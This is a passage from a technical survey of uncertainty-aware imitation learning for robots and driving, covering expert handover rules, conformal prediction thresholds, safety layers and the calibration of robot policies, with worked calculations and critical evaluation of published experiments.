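In the third row, a human tries to correct a confident error. Under these requirements, an overconfident learner keeps half the control even while the human steers against it. If the mixture picks the human's or the learner's action at random at each step, the wrong action still happens about half the time. These requirements are therefore weaker than the thesis's claim that UPMS guarantees the expert's ability to intervene.

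Diaz Cabrera tested UPMS on lane following in a simulator of Duckietown, a miniature town for driving research. Each method trained for 10 episodes, or 5,120 steps in all, and the experiment ran three times. The human had full control during the first episode and then intervened only as each method required or allowed. The simulator deducted points for driving in the opposite lane or against its direction, and it counted departures from the road separately.

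The comparison included AggreVaTe, a relative of DAgger that also tries random actions, and a run in which only the human drove. Of the three modified versions of UPMS, one left out random exploration, one added the learner's own predictions to its training data, and one did both.

| Method | Departures from the road | Penalties | Expert queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 2 | 9.06 | 5,120 |
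| Plain DAgger | 1 | 32.88 | 2,924 |
| AggreVaTe | 13 | 252.63 | 4,440 |
| DropoutDAgger | 5 | 17.87 | 2,826 |
| UPMS | 1 | 10.18 | 994 |
| UPMS, no exploration | 1 | 9.18 | 931 |
| UPMS, own predictions | 0 | 12.74 | 1,175 |
| UPMS, both changes | 0 | 3.53 | 1,100 |

The thesis concludes that methods that use uncertainty make training safer and need less help from the expert. The results for UPMS are good evidence that it needs less help. If 512 of its 994 queries came from the first episode, the human steered in only about 10 per cent of the remaining steps, compared with about 50 per cent for DropoutDAgger.

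The claim about safety is weaker. DropoutDAgger left the road five times and plain DAgger once, so the method that used uncertainty did worse on the most serious measure, although it had fewer penalties. Apart from AggreVaTe's 13 departures, which stand out, the counts are too small to rank the methods. If two methods were equally likely to leave the road, six departures would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22 per cent of the time. The same caution applies equally to DropoutDAgger's comparison with UPMS.

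The human driving alone left the road twice. Basic UPMS had slightly more penalties than the human, so its safety may come entirely from the human's driving. Under UPMS the human could steer whenever they saw a problem, while under DropoutDAgger they had to wait for the algorithm to hand over control. The experiment changed both the uncertainty rule and the human's freedom to intervene, so we can't tell which reduced the penalties. Testing a version with the same freedom but no uncertainty estimate would have settled this. HG-DAgger is close to such a version, but Kelly and colleagues tested it on a different task and didn't compare it with UPMS.

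It is also unclear whether the DropoutDAgger baseline follows the original rule. The thesis gives its setting as a variance above 0.1, whereas the original rule counts how many runs are close to the expert's action. If the baseline used variance alone, it lacked the comparison with the expert's action that stops confident errors. Diaz Cabrera suggests that a badly chosen threshold, poor uncertainty estimates or awkward sharing of control with a human could explain the five departures.

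All these figures describe the human and the learner together during training. Diaz Cabrera did not test the learned policies on their own and lists this as future work. Such a test would be especially important for the two versions that never left the road, because both trained partly on their own predictions. When such a prediction is wrong and the human doesn't correct it, training makes the network more confident in the error.

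### Uncertainty in simulated driving

Three further studies used uncertainty in driving, either to call in a different controller or to decide when a human should supply data.

Choi, Lee and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*, wanted an estimate that needs only one run of the network. Their network outputs several possible steering actions, each with a weight π_k, a mean μ_k and a variance σ_k². The total variance then splits into two parts:

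total variance = Σ π_k (μ_k − μ̄)² + Σ π_k σ_k²

where μ̄ is the weighted average of the means. Choi and colleagues interpret the first part as epistemic uncertainty and the second as aleatoric. When the first part is high, their system switches from an aggressive learned controller to a cautious rule-based one. In an artificial test, the first part was high in a region without training data, while a comparison method with 50 dropout runs hardly registered the gap. They then put a virtual car into recorded traffic from US Highway 101 and report that it drove more safely than the alternatives they tried.

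The split can give the wrong answer when there are two good options. If the experts steer 20 degrees left or 20 degrees right around an obstacle, equally often and with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the first part is 400 and the second is 4. The system would treat a well-documented choice as a lack of knowledge and hand over control. For a car this may only mean unnecessary caution, but the guide would stop its user at every bollard. Recorded traffic is also a limited test, because the recorded drivers can't brake or make room for the car being tested.

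Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, also switch to another controller, but they let a search procedure find the threshold. Their fallback is a model predictive controller, a program that repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the vehicle. The search works as follows:

1. Draw several candidate thresholds from a bell curve.
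2. Run the task with each one and introduce a disturbance, such as an obstacle that the policy has never seen.
3. Score each run. Completing the task earns T points, where T is the maximum number of steps, and each step under the learned policy earns one more.
4. Move the bell curve to the best candidates and repeat.

Without points for using the learned policy, the best threshold would be zero and the fallback would always drive. But these points also reward late handovers. Suppose T is 100 and the fallback can still avoid an obstacle if it takes over within 10 steps of the obstacle's appearance. Handing over after two steps earns 102 points, and handing over after nine earns 109. The search therefore favours thresholds that delay the handover for most of those 10 steps, which is risky if the next obstacle is a little closer. One way to correct this would be to give extra points for the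 distance kept from the obstacle.

The method worked in simulation on a cart that balances a pole and on a one-fifth-scale rally car driving at 5 metres a second. The car's policy, which had only a camera image as input, handed over control in time to avoid an unfamiliar obstacle. But Lee and colleagues say that uncertainty on the rally track rose far later than ideal. In the cart task, uncertainty grew with the size of a new object in the image and was extremely sensitive to its colour, so they switched to greyscale images. With a threshold the search found using one set of objects, the policy may therefore hand over control too late for a small or dull-coloured one.

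In *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (Cui, Isele and colleagues, 2019), a human takes over when the policy's recent uncertainty is too high, with the aim of collecting useful training data before the car gets into serious trouble. The uncertainty estimate comes from 20 dropout runs per image, with the steering angles sorted into bins. It combines how spread out the results are, how many differ from the most common one and how much they have changed since the last image. If all 20 runs give the same wrong angle on two images in a row, all three quantities are zero.

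Twelve people drove in CARLA, a driving simulator, for a total of two hours under each of three conditions. In the first, the policy took control at random 40 per cent of the time, much as in DAgger. In the second, the simulator added random noise to the human's steering. The third used the uncertainty rule. An infraction was a collision, driving onto the kerb or crossing into the opposite lane. The last two columns show how often the resulting policies completed test drives through junctions in the training town and in a new one.

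| Data collection | Infraction rate while collecting | Success, training town | Success, new town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 20.05% | 58% | 44% |
| Random noise | 19.54% | 73% | 51% |
| Uncertainty rule | 13.83% | 74% | 61% |

The uncertainty rule made data collection safer and produced the best policy in the new town. In the training town, its policy did about as well as the one produced with random noise. Uncertainty also helped in choosing among existing recordings. Adding the most uncertain ones to a small starter set raised success in the training town to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for a random selection of the same size and 55 per cent for all the recordings. These gains are useful in training, but the best policy still failed on more than a quarter of the test drives in the training town.

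The estimate was much less effective at detecting unfamiliar surroundings. Cui and colleagues report median uncertainties that average 0.788 in the training town and 0.820 in the new one, with similarly small differences between familiar and new weather. Uncertainty varied more with the planned manoeuvre. In the training town, in familiar weather and without other traffic, the median was 0.694 for following the road and 0.868 for turning right. A single threshold would mostly separate turns from straight driving. Cui and colleagues recommend different thresholds for different commands, and Chernova and Veloso reached much the same conclusion about decision boundaries.

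Their test of the alarm also gives credit for late warnings. An alarm counts as correct if an infraction follows within 3, 5 or 10 steps, depending on the version. Three steps took about a second, so an alarm one step before a collision, with about a third of a second to react, counts as a success. Cui and colleagues found that the measured performance depended on the length of this window. For safety, the test should also require a minimum warning time, so that alarms too late to be useful count as missed failures.

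None of these rules has a known error rate. Researchers chose the thresholds by hand, by search or from past takeovers, and each retraining changes the uncertainty estimates to which the thresholds apply. Conformal prediction addresses part of this problem by using past scores to set thresholds that achieve a chosen error rate.

### What a simulated supervisor leaves out

In most of these experiments the expert was a program that could supply an action at any step and take over with little or no delay. At 5 metres a second, the rally car travels 5 metres before a person who needs one second to look up and grip the wheel can take over. An alarm that gives the program plenty of time may therefore come too late for a person.

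UPMS did have a human expert, but Diaz Cabrera assumes that this person is always attentive. The formula can't be used to check this assumption, because it assigns infinite uncertainty to anyone who isn't steering. A supervisor who is watching closely and sees no reason to act gets the same value as one who has fallen asleep. If the learner then becomes uncertain, neither qualifies for control, and the method doesn't define what happens. A real system would need a third option, such as stopping. Diaz Cabrera acknowledges that a human driver's uncertainty depends on attention, trust in the machine and confidence in their own ability, and leaves a better measure to later work.

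HG-DAgger depends on the human even more, because only the human can start a handover. Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable wherever the human can't quickly recognise a dangerous situation and react. That probably rules out the guide's remote assistant, whose response would come too late.

Supervision also becomes duller as the policy improves. In the last training round of HG-DAgger, the policy avoided trouble so well that the human supplied fewer labels than planned. A person can still concentrate in such a round because the session is short and they know the experiment is about takeovers. Someone who has supervised a machine for weeks and intervened only twice may no longer be paying attention. They may also have learned to ignore the alarm if most of its warnings were false, whereas a simulated expert keeps responding the same way however many false alarms it gets.

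A supervisor's late or missed responses can greatly reduce safety. If an alarm comes early enough for 95 of 100 errors, and the supervisor responds in time to 70 per cent of those alarms, about a third of the errors go uncorrected. A simulation with a perfect expert would count only the 5 errors without a timely alarm.

Measuring the human's share would require long sessions with few real failures and a record of how quickly people respond. The drivers in the study by Cui and colleagues spent an average of ten minutes on each condition. They ranked the conditions by how easy the car was to control. No method was clearly harder, but the drivers were divided over the uncertainty rule. Cui and colleagues suggest that experience with driving or video games may explain the division, so a handover that suits one supervisor may not suit another.

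## What can be proved: conformal thresholds and safety layers

Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik introduced the first version of conformal prediction in 1998. The method makes no assumption about how a network works or how good its uncertainty estimates are, so it applies even to overconfident classifiers. But the chosen error rate holds only for new cases of the same kind as the past cases used for calibration. The choice of those past cases also determines whether the method bounds the rate of false alarms or of missed failures.

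### Setting the threshold

Suppose the guide's developers want an alarm that seldom interrupts a good walk. They give each walk a single score, the highest uncertainty on any of its images, because neighbouring images are too alike to count as separate evidence. Then they proceed as follows:

1. Finish training the guide and its uncertainty estimate, and freeze both.
2. Record the scores of n new successful rollouts.
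3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the kth smallest score as the handover threshold.
5. On later walks, raise an alarm as soon as the uncertainty exceeds the threshold.

With 50 successful rollouts and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 46th smallest score, because 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46. A new successful rollout of the same kind then triggers a false alarm at most 10 per cent of the time.

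The proof requires the data to be exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines this as every ordering of the data having the same probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although they are not independent.

If the new walk's score is exchangeable with the 50 old ones and no two scores are equal, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the sorted list. It exceeds the 46th smallest old score only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8 per cent. In general,

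P(false alarm | success) = 1 − k/(n + 1) ≤ α

Ties can only lower this probability. The argument does not depend on the quality of the scores, so the bound would hold even if the "uncertainty" were a random number.

The scores must come from new walks because the network has usually fitted its training walks closely, so its uncertainty on them will be lower and would set the threshold too low. The procedure also needs a minimum number of walks, since k can't exceed n. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99 successful walks; with fewer, the threshold is infinite and the alarm never sounds.

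The 10 per cent is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the collection of the 50 walks. A developer collects them only once, and that set may produce a higher rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the exact distribution of the error rate across calibration sets. By their formula, about 43 per cent of possible sets of 50 walks lead to an actual false-alarm rate above 10 per cent, and 11 per cent lead to one above 15 per cent. They suggest using about 1,000 calibration examples, which typically keeps the rate between 8 and 12 per cent.

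### A bound on missed failures needs failures

This procedure limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the calculation includes no failures. An alarm based on random numbers would stop about 10 per cent of successful walks and only about 10 per cent of failing ones. A real uncertainty estimate should do better, but the theorem doesn't establish by how much. If the guide's uncertainty estimate is as low just before it steps into a manhole as on ordinary pavement, the alarm won't sound, even though the bound on false alarms still holds.

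The same rank argument can bound missed failures if the developer has scores from failures. Suppose there are M of them, and the acceptable miss rate is ε. The alarm should then sound whenever the uncertainty reaches the kth smallest failure score, with k = ⌊ε(M + 1)⌋, rounded down. A new failure escapes only if its score is among the k lowest of the M + 1, so

P(no alarm | failure) ≤ k/(M + 1) ≤ ε

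For a 5 per cent miss rate, k is at least 1 only if there are 19 or more failures. With exactly 19, the threshold is the lowest failure score.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) prove a bound of this type and suggest using about 30 unsafe examples for the 5 per cent level. They tested the bound on a driver warning system that predicts how close other cars will come. On recorded traffic, the miss rate stayed below the bound, and in many of their setups fewer than 1 per cent of safe situations triggered a warning.

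Such a low false-alarm rate is possible only if the scores separate failures from successes. In the guide's earlier 200 short walks, 20 of the 62 failures had scores just like those of successes, so any threshold that misses at most 5 per cent of failures has to stop every walk. Bounding the missed failures of an overconfident classifier therefore tends to replace them with constant false alarms. This is safer, but users may switch the device off.

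Too few failures have a similar effect. Luo and colleagues prove that no warning system that relies only on the order of the scores can guarantee a miss rate of ε for every distribution and have a false-alarm rate below

1 − (1 + M)ε

To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5 per cent from nine recorded failures, an alarm must go off on at least half of all safe walks, however good the uncertainty estimate is.

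The failures must also come from the policy itself, in the conditions of use, so expert recordings can't be used. If the guide fails on one walk in 1,000, collecting 30 failures takes about 30,000 walks with someone ready to catch the user. After retraining, the guide will fail in different places, so the old scores no longer apply. The score should include only the uncertainty up to the last moment when an alarm could help. Otherwise, a warning that sounds as the user falls will count as a success.

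In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) reduce the effort required by showing a person recordings or simulations of the robot's own behaviour. The person stops each run when it becomes unsafe, or developers mark a state several steps before the failure. The alarm sounds when the robot comes within a distance r of any of these states. The method chooses r by comparing each of these states with all the others, so it needs no separate calibration data and can work with about 25 failures.

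This method doesn't use the policy's confidence, which is an advantage when the policy is overconfident. But it needs a measure of distance between states, and a poor measure produces many false alarms. If the measure rates a manhole as similar to asphalt, the alarm will sound on asphalt too. Failures can be collected safely in simulation, but the bound applies to the real robot only if its failures resemble the simulated ones.

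Luo and colleagues state that such small samples give a weaker kind of guarantee. With 30 failures and the threshold at the lowest failure score, the average miss rate over many calibrations is 1/31, or 3.2 per cent. But about 21 per cent of calibrations give a threshold that misses more than 5 per cent of failures. Proving with 95 per cent confidence that one particular threshold misses fewer than 5 per cent would take about 60 failures with no misses.

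Misses can also be correlated. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters to a company with a large fleet, but little to an individual driver, who rarely faces more than one collision. They found little correlation in two sets of driving data. But if a city repaved its kerbs in a new colour, the guide could make the same miss for hundreds of users in one week.

### Sets of actions, and when to ask for help

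Conformal prediction can also work directly with the classifier's probabilities. Instead of one action, it outputs a set of actions that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The score of a calibration example is now one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right action. With q̂ as the kth smallest of these scores, the set for a new image x is

C(x) = { all actions with a probability of at least 1 − q̂ }

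The right action is missing from the prediction set only if its score exceeds q̂, and by the rank argument this happens with probability at most α.

This corrects overconfidence. Suppose the developers have 99 calibration images, each from a different walk, and set α to 0.1, so that k is 90. On 84 images, the guide gives the expert's instruction a probability of at least 0.95. On the other 15, it is confidently wrong and gives the expert's instruction a probability between 0.001 and 0.02. The 90th smallest score therefore comes from one of these 15 images. If the guide gave the expert's instruction a probability of 0.01 on that image, q̂ is 0.99, and the set includes every instruction with a probability of at least 0.01.

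A new image with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 therefore produces a set of all three instructions, despite the guide's high confidence in the first. If the guide had made only 5 errors, the 90th smallest score would have belonged to a correct answer, and the set would have included only instructions with a probability of about 0.95 or more. More frequent errors thus produce larger sets, even when the classifier's confidence is high.

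In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) turned such sets into a rule for handing over control, in a system called KnowNo. A large language model plans what a robot should do, in these steps:

1. The model receives a written description of the scene and the user's instruction, and it lists four possible next actions. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
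2. The model gives each option a probability, as in a multiple-choice test.
3. Conformal prediction keeps the options above the calibrated threshold.
4. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the prediction set should include both options and the robot should ask which to use. The fifth option lets the planner indicate that none of the other four fits, which the guide's three-way softmax can't do. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot fails only when the right option is missing from the set, so the bound on how often that happens is also a bound on how often tasks fail.

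Tasks with several steps need more care because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues use calibration tasks that follow the correct actions throughout, and give each task one score based on the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step. This suffices because a robot that has acted correctly so far, alone or with help, is still on the same path as in calibration, and its first wrong action already counts as a failure. Ross and Bagnell used the same reasoning when they considered only the first mistake.

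The drawback is more requests for help on long tasks. Suppose the guide's steps are independent and the right instruction can be missing from the prediction set on at most 10 per cent of 200-step walks. It can then be missing on only about one step in 1,900. The threshold would have to admit very improbable instructions, and the guide might ask for help at almost every corner.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps. The target success rate was 75 per cent, and each method with help had 50 trials.

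| Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Adding up uncalibrated probabilities | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues had tuned the uncalibrated method in simulation to match KnowNo's planning errors, so the two methods should be compared by how much help they needed. KnowNo needed less, but it still called a person in nearly every trial. In another test, they replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards the last two options on the list. KnowNo still met its target rate, but it asked for help on 86 per cent of tasks, up from 67 per cent.

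The guarantee is an average over all tasks, so most of the errors can fall in cases where the robot acts without asking. Suppose the prediction set omits the right option in 100 of 1,000 cases, as a 10 per cent error level allows, and the robot acts without asking in 300. If all 100 errors are among those 300, a third of its independent actions are wrong. The guarantee can also hold when all the errors occur in one kind of place. Angelopoulos and Bates describe two groups that make up 90 and 10 per cent of cases. The sets always contain the right answer for the larger group and never for the smaller, which gives exactly 90 per cent coverage overall.

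For the guide, the small group could be kerbs. The developers can calibrate kerbs separately, which bounds the error rate at kerbs too, but they need enough kerb examples and the device has to be able to recognise a kerb. A guarantee for every individual image is impossible in general without further assumptions.

Ambiguity causes the opposite problem. At the bollard, the set contains both "left" and "right", so the guide asks for help although either would do. Ren and colleagues have a version for tasks with several acceptable actions, which only requires the set to contain at least one of them. Their guarantee assumes that the scene description is correct, the robot can carry out the chosen action, and the person helps faithfully. It no longer applies if the person picks an option without looking.

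### When the cases change

The correction for overconfidence holds only while new cases resemble the calibration cases. In the example with 99 images, the guide admitted every instruction to which it gave a probability of at least 0.01. Suppose it then snows, and the guide gives the right instruction a probability below 0.01 on 30 per cent of images. With the threshold unchanged, the right instruction is missing three times as often as promised. Nothing warns the developers, because the proof assumed that conditions would not change in this way.

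If the calibration images come from expert walks, the guide's own wrong turns, as well as snow, take it outside the guarantee. KnowNo avoids this problem by counting the first wrong action as a failure, but the guide has to keep working after a mistake.

Several variants allow for some change. Weighted conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates describe, handles a known change in how common each kind of case is. Each calibration case gets the weight

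w(x) = how likely x is in use / how likely x was in calibration

and the threshold is the score at which the weights add up to a share 1 − α of the total, with the new case included in that total. Suppose 5 of the 50 successful calibration walks took place in rain, but half of all walks in use will. Each rainy walk gets a weight of 5 and each dry one about 0.56. If the rainy walks have the five highest scores, the threshold moves from the lowest of these to the highest. With the old threshold, a successful walk in the rain would have raised a false alarm about five times in six.

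The method adds two assumptions:

- The developer must know the weights. They can estimate the share of rainy walks, but hardly the likelihood of every possible image.
- Within each kind of case, the link between the input and the score or right answer must stay the same. If a quiet street becomes a busy one, the view of the crossing may not change while the right instruction does.

Weighting also can't make up for missing data if no calibration walk took place in snow. Even in the rain example, the 50 weighted walks are equivalent to only about 18 equally weighted ones, by the usual measure of effective sample size, so the true error rate can be further from the target.

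Another variant allows for gradual drift by giving old cases less weight. Let δ_i be the total variation distance between the source of case i and the source of the new case, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any event. Let w_i be the weights, scaled so that they and the new case's share add up to 1. Then

error rate ≤ α + 2 Σ w_i δ_i

With 50 equally weighted walks, each at a distance of 0.1, the bound on false alarms rises from 10 to about 30 per cent. The formula shows how quickly a guarantee weakens, but nobody can measure these distances in practice, as Angelopoulos and Bates note when they apply a moving window of recent cases to temperature forecasts. The window restored the target rate soon after an abrupt change in the data, but without a formal bound.

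Online methods make no assumption about the change at all and instead adjust the threshold after every outcome. In a simple version, q_t is the threshold for the tth successful walk, e_t is 1 if that walk raised a false alarm and 0 if not, and γ is a step size:

q_(t+1) = q_t + γ(e_t − α)

Adding up these steps over T walks gives

average false-alarm rate = α + (q_(T+1) − q_1) / (γT)

If uncertainty lies between 0 and 1, the threshold can't drift far outside that range, so the last term shrinks as T grows. With γ = 0.05, the average is within about 2 percentage points of the target after 1,000 successful walks, however the weather changes.

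But a guarantee about the long-run average is weak protection. On the first snowy days, about 20 successful walks in a row could trigger false alarms before the threshold rose enough. The method also needs the outcome of every walk. The guide stops after an alarm, so nobody learns whether the walk would have succeeded unless a person checks the rejected instruction. To control missed failures in the same way, the guide would have to learn from accidents.

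### A layer that allows only safe actions

The other route to a guarantee ignores the classifier's confidence. A safety layer takes whatever action the policy proposes and maps it into a set of actions that a separate calculation has shown to be safe. Geiger and Straehle turn their worst-case test of safety into a calculation with a safety cost d, which is above zero in a collision, and the total

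w(s, a) = min over own later policies [ max over others' behaviour and over time of d ]

The action a is safe in state s if w(s, a) is at most zero.

The guide offers a simple case. With the walking speed, reaction time and stopping distance from the earlier kerb example, a user who hears "go straight" for 0.2 seconds and then "stop" covers

1.4 × (0.2 + 0.8) + 0.6 = 2.0 metres

"Go straight" is therefore safe only if the kerb is at least 2 metres away. At 1.9 metres, the layer replaces it with "stop", even if the classifier's confidence is 0.9999.

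If every action passes this test, the guarantee carries over from step to step. A safe action leaves at least one safe way to continue, and the next action in that continuation is safe by the same definition. So a safe action remains available at least until the end of the planning period. This holds only if the system starts in a safe state and the fallback works as assumed in the calculation.

A car has a continuous range of steering and braking commands, so a program can't check each one. Geiger and Straehle check a finite sample, using a few fallback manoeuvres such as an emergency stop, and then extend the result to the commands in between. Using only a few manoeuvres may reject some safe actions but never admits an unsafe one. They offer two ways to extend the result:

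- **Limited sensitivity.** Suppose that changing a command by one unit changes w by at most L. If w is −2 for a certain command, every command within 2/L of it is also safe.
- **Corners.** If the vehicle's motion is linear, the safety cost is convex and every manoeuvre is a fixed sequence of commands, then w is highest at a corner of any flat-sided region of commands. If the corners are safe, the whole region is.

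The sensitivity L can grow as β^T, where β is the largest factor by which one step can magnify a difference and T is the number of steps. Over 20 steps, a β of 1.1 gives a factor of about 7, but a β of 1.5 gives more than 3,000, and each check then covers almost nothing. The corner method avoids this growth but requires linear dynamics, which real vehicles do not have.

Once the layer has the safe set, it divides the range of possible commands into pieces. It can leave safe pieces as they are and map each unsafe piece smoothly into the safe set. The probability of every final command is then easy to compute, so the policy can train with the layer in place and learn to recover from its corrections. Geiger and Straehle report that, on recorded highway traffic, the policy imitated nearly as well as policies without a safety constraint.

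The guarantee depends on the model of the world behind it. The calculation treats the vehicle's response to each command as known and assigns all uncertainty to the behaviour of "others". The designer has to limit that behaviour, because otherwise a car could mount the pavement at any moment and no instruction to a pedestrian would be safe. The guarantee then doesn't cover anything the designer ruled out. For example, a user who takes 1.2 seconds to react instead of the assumed 0.8 walks another 0.56 metres and ends up in the road.

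### Where perception errors come back in

The calculation also assumes that the current state is known, but a machine with a camera has to estimate it. If the guide places the kerb at 2.3 metres when it is at 1.8, the layer approves an unsafe instruction even though every step of the proof is valid. If the distance estimate is never more than half a metre too long, the layer can easily allow for the error by requiring 2.5 metres. But a network that mistakes a manhole for asphalt reports no obstacle, and no margin can correct for that. An overconfident classifier can therefore make the safety layer fail by giving it false information about the scene.

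One remedy is to let the margin depend on the uncertainty of the estimate. Angelopoulos and Bates show how to calibrate such margins. Suppose the guide's vision system outputs a distance and a standard deviation σ. On each of at least 99 test approaches to a kerb, the developers record the largest value of

(estimated distance − true distance) / σ

and take the conformal threshold at the 1 per cent level. If it is 3, the layer should require 2 + 3σ metres. With a σ of 0.1 metres on a clear day, "go straight" is allowed down to 2.3 metres; with a σ of 0.4 in fog, only down to 3.2. The worst-case guarantee has now become a statistical one, since the margin is too small on up to 1 per cent of approaches. It also holds only for approaches like those in the test. If σ stays at 0.1 in fog because the vision system is overconfident there, the filter stops the user too late.

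Feldman and colleagues built a filter that uses a calibrated warning and needs no model of what makes a state unsafe. Their controller plans a short way ahead. When the planned states come too close to those where a person had flagged failures, it switches to a backup mode that steers towards states from earlier safe runs. They tested it in 30 quadcopter flights on six navigation tasks and report that it improved safety. But the bound on misses applies to the original controller's failures. The backup mode can fail in new ways, and the filter changes which states the drone reaches, so a developer would have to recalibrate the combined system to get a bound for it.

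### Training closer to danger

In *SAFE-GIL*, Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024) argue that safety filters are still hard to build for robots that rely on cameras and cannot measure their state directly. Their method instead does the safety calculation during data collection, when the state is often available, and the finished policy runs without a filter.

The calculation gives each state x a value V(x), the closest the robot will come to failure if it does its best while a disturbance of limited size does its worst. A state with a value of zero or less is unrecoverable under the worst disturbance. While the expert is in control, the system adds the disturbance that lowers V fastest:

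executed action = expert's action + disturbance

The disturbance repeatedly pushes the expert towards obstacles, and the recordings include the recoveries that ordinary demonstrations lack. Only the expert's own actions serve as training labels. The strength of the push varies randomly up to a set limit, so that the data also include milder situations.

In simulation, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal among obstacles at a speed of 1 metre per second. The limit on the disturbance was a fraction of the robot's maximum turning rate.

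| Limit on the disturbance | Collision rate | Average cost of safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 2,975 |
| 40% | 11% | 3,089 |
| 60% | 7% | 3,156 |

Stronger pushes cut collisions by almost two thirds but worsened the safe runs by about 6 per cent on a measure that combines distance to the goal, contact with obstacles and control effort. Random noise did not improve safety in this task, which suggests that the direction of the push matters. Ciftci and colleagues warn that the expert may also fail to recover if the pushes are too strong.

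This approach has no bound on the error rate, and 7 per cent of runs still ended in a collision. Training also requires a model of the robot and a map of the danger. For the wheeled robot, whose state is only a position and a heading, a grid of about a million points took 17 seconds to solve, but such grids grow exponentially with the number of state variables. For the guide, a simulator could supply the map, or sighted walkers could practise recovering from the edge of a mock kerb, where a late correction is harmless.

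## Robots that watch for their own failures

No training method prevents every failure, so a robot also needs to detect failures during operation. The simplest signal is the policy's own confidence. Large robot policies that choose actions by classification already compute it, but it can warn of a failure only if it is lower when the robot is about to fail.

### Are large robot policies calibrated?

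Zollo and Zemel tested four vision-language-action models (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm follows written instructions such as "open the middle drawer of the cabinet". They used four task sets, each with ten tasks and 50 starting positions per task, so each model made 500 attempts per set. They also tested two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three of the sets, for a total of 22 combinations of model and task set.

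OpenVLA describes each movement with seven numbers, one of which opens or closes the gripper, and chooses each number from a fixed list. The confidence is the average of the seven chosen values' probabilities:

c = (1/7) Σ max p_d(k)

Here d runs over the seven numbers and k over the values in the list. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.7, 0.85, 0.6 and 0.99, the confidence is their average, 0.83. Lowering the 0.6 to 0.2 reduces it only to 0.77, so the average can hide serious doubt about one part of the movement. Using the lowest probability instead gave the best calibration for MolmoAct, but across all four models it raised the average calibration error from 0.14 to 0.27.

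The main results compare whether the robot completes the task with its confidence before the first movement, when a warning leaves the most time to act. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.046 to 0.381, as these examples show:

| Model and task set | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 |
| NORA, Goal | 88.0% | 0.065 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 |
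| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on the task sets where they succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. Zollo and Zemel suggest this is because UniVLA and NORA output compressed codes for movements, so their probabilities are less directly tied to what the arm does.

The errors also go in different directions. NORA succeeded at 96 per cent of the Object tasks, so even a constant confidence of 1 would have been only 0.04 too high. Most of its 0.21 error must therefore come from confidence that was too low. OpenVLA failed almost half of the LIBERO-10 tasks, and if its confidence was too high throughout, it averaged about 0.91. A handover threshold that suits one model could stop the other constantly or fail to stop it at all.

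Calibration error doesn't show whether confidence is lower on the attempts that fail. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), depends partly on this. A forecast that always equals the success rate s has a Brier score of s(1 − s). For OpenVLA on the Spatial tasks, s is 0.828, so the constant forecast scores 0.142, while the model's confidence scored slightly worse, at 0.150. By the same calculation from the published figures, the constant forecast scores better in all 22 combinations. A developer wouldn't know the success rate in advance, and poor calibration also raises the Brier score, so the confidence may still contain useful information, but it is a weak basis for an alarm before the first movement.

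### Confidence during the task

Confidence became more useful once the robot had started the task. In six settings with OpenVLA, calibration error fell sharply until about halfway through, then levelled off or rose again. The gap in confidence between successful and failed attempts was also usually widest around then.

The error rises late because the policy can still assign a high probability to its next movement after a bottle has fallen over, when the task may be impossible to complete. Averaging the confidence since the start separated successes from failures better. However, even the attempts with the lowest averages had high confidence at the end, though almost none of them succeeded.

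Zollo and Zemel illustrate a possible alarm with a robot that has to put a wine bottle on a rack. The alarm would stop the robot if the robot's confidence is in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task and its arm is close to an object. In one failed attempt, this would have stopped the arm before it knocked the bottle over. In another attempt, confidence fell below the threshold during a grasp, but the robot went on to succeed. These are selected examples, not a test of the alarm. The stages depend on the total length of the attempt, which isn't known until the attempt ends.

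Zollo and Zemel tried two ways of improving calibration. One gives the model 20 rewordings of the instruction and averages the resulting confidences, while the robot still carries out the action for the original wording. With OpenVLA, this reduced calibration error from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial tasks, from 0.060 to 0.036 on the Object tasks and from 0.151 to 0.116 on the Goal tasks. Calibration error hardly changed for the other three models, which they tested only on the Spatial tasks.

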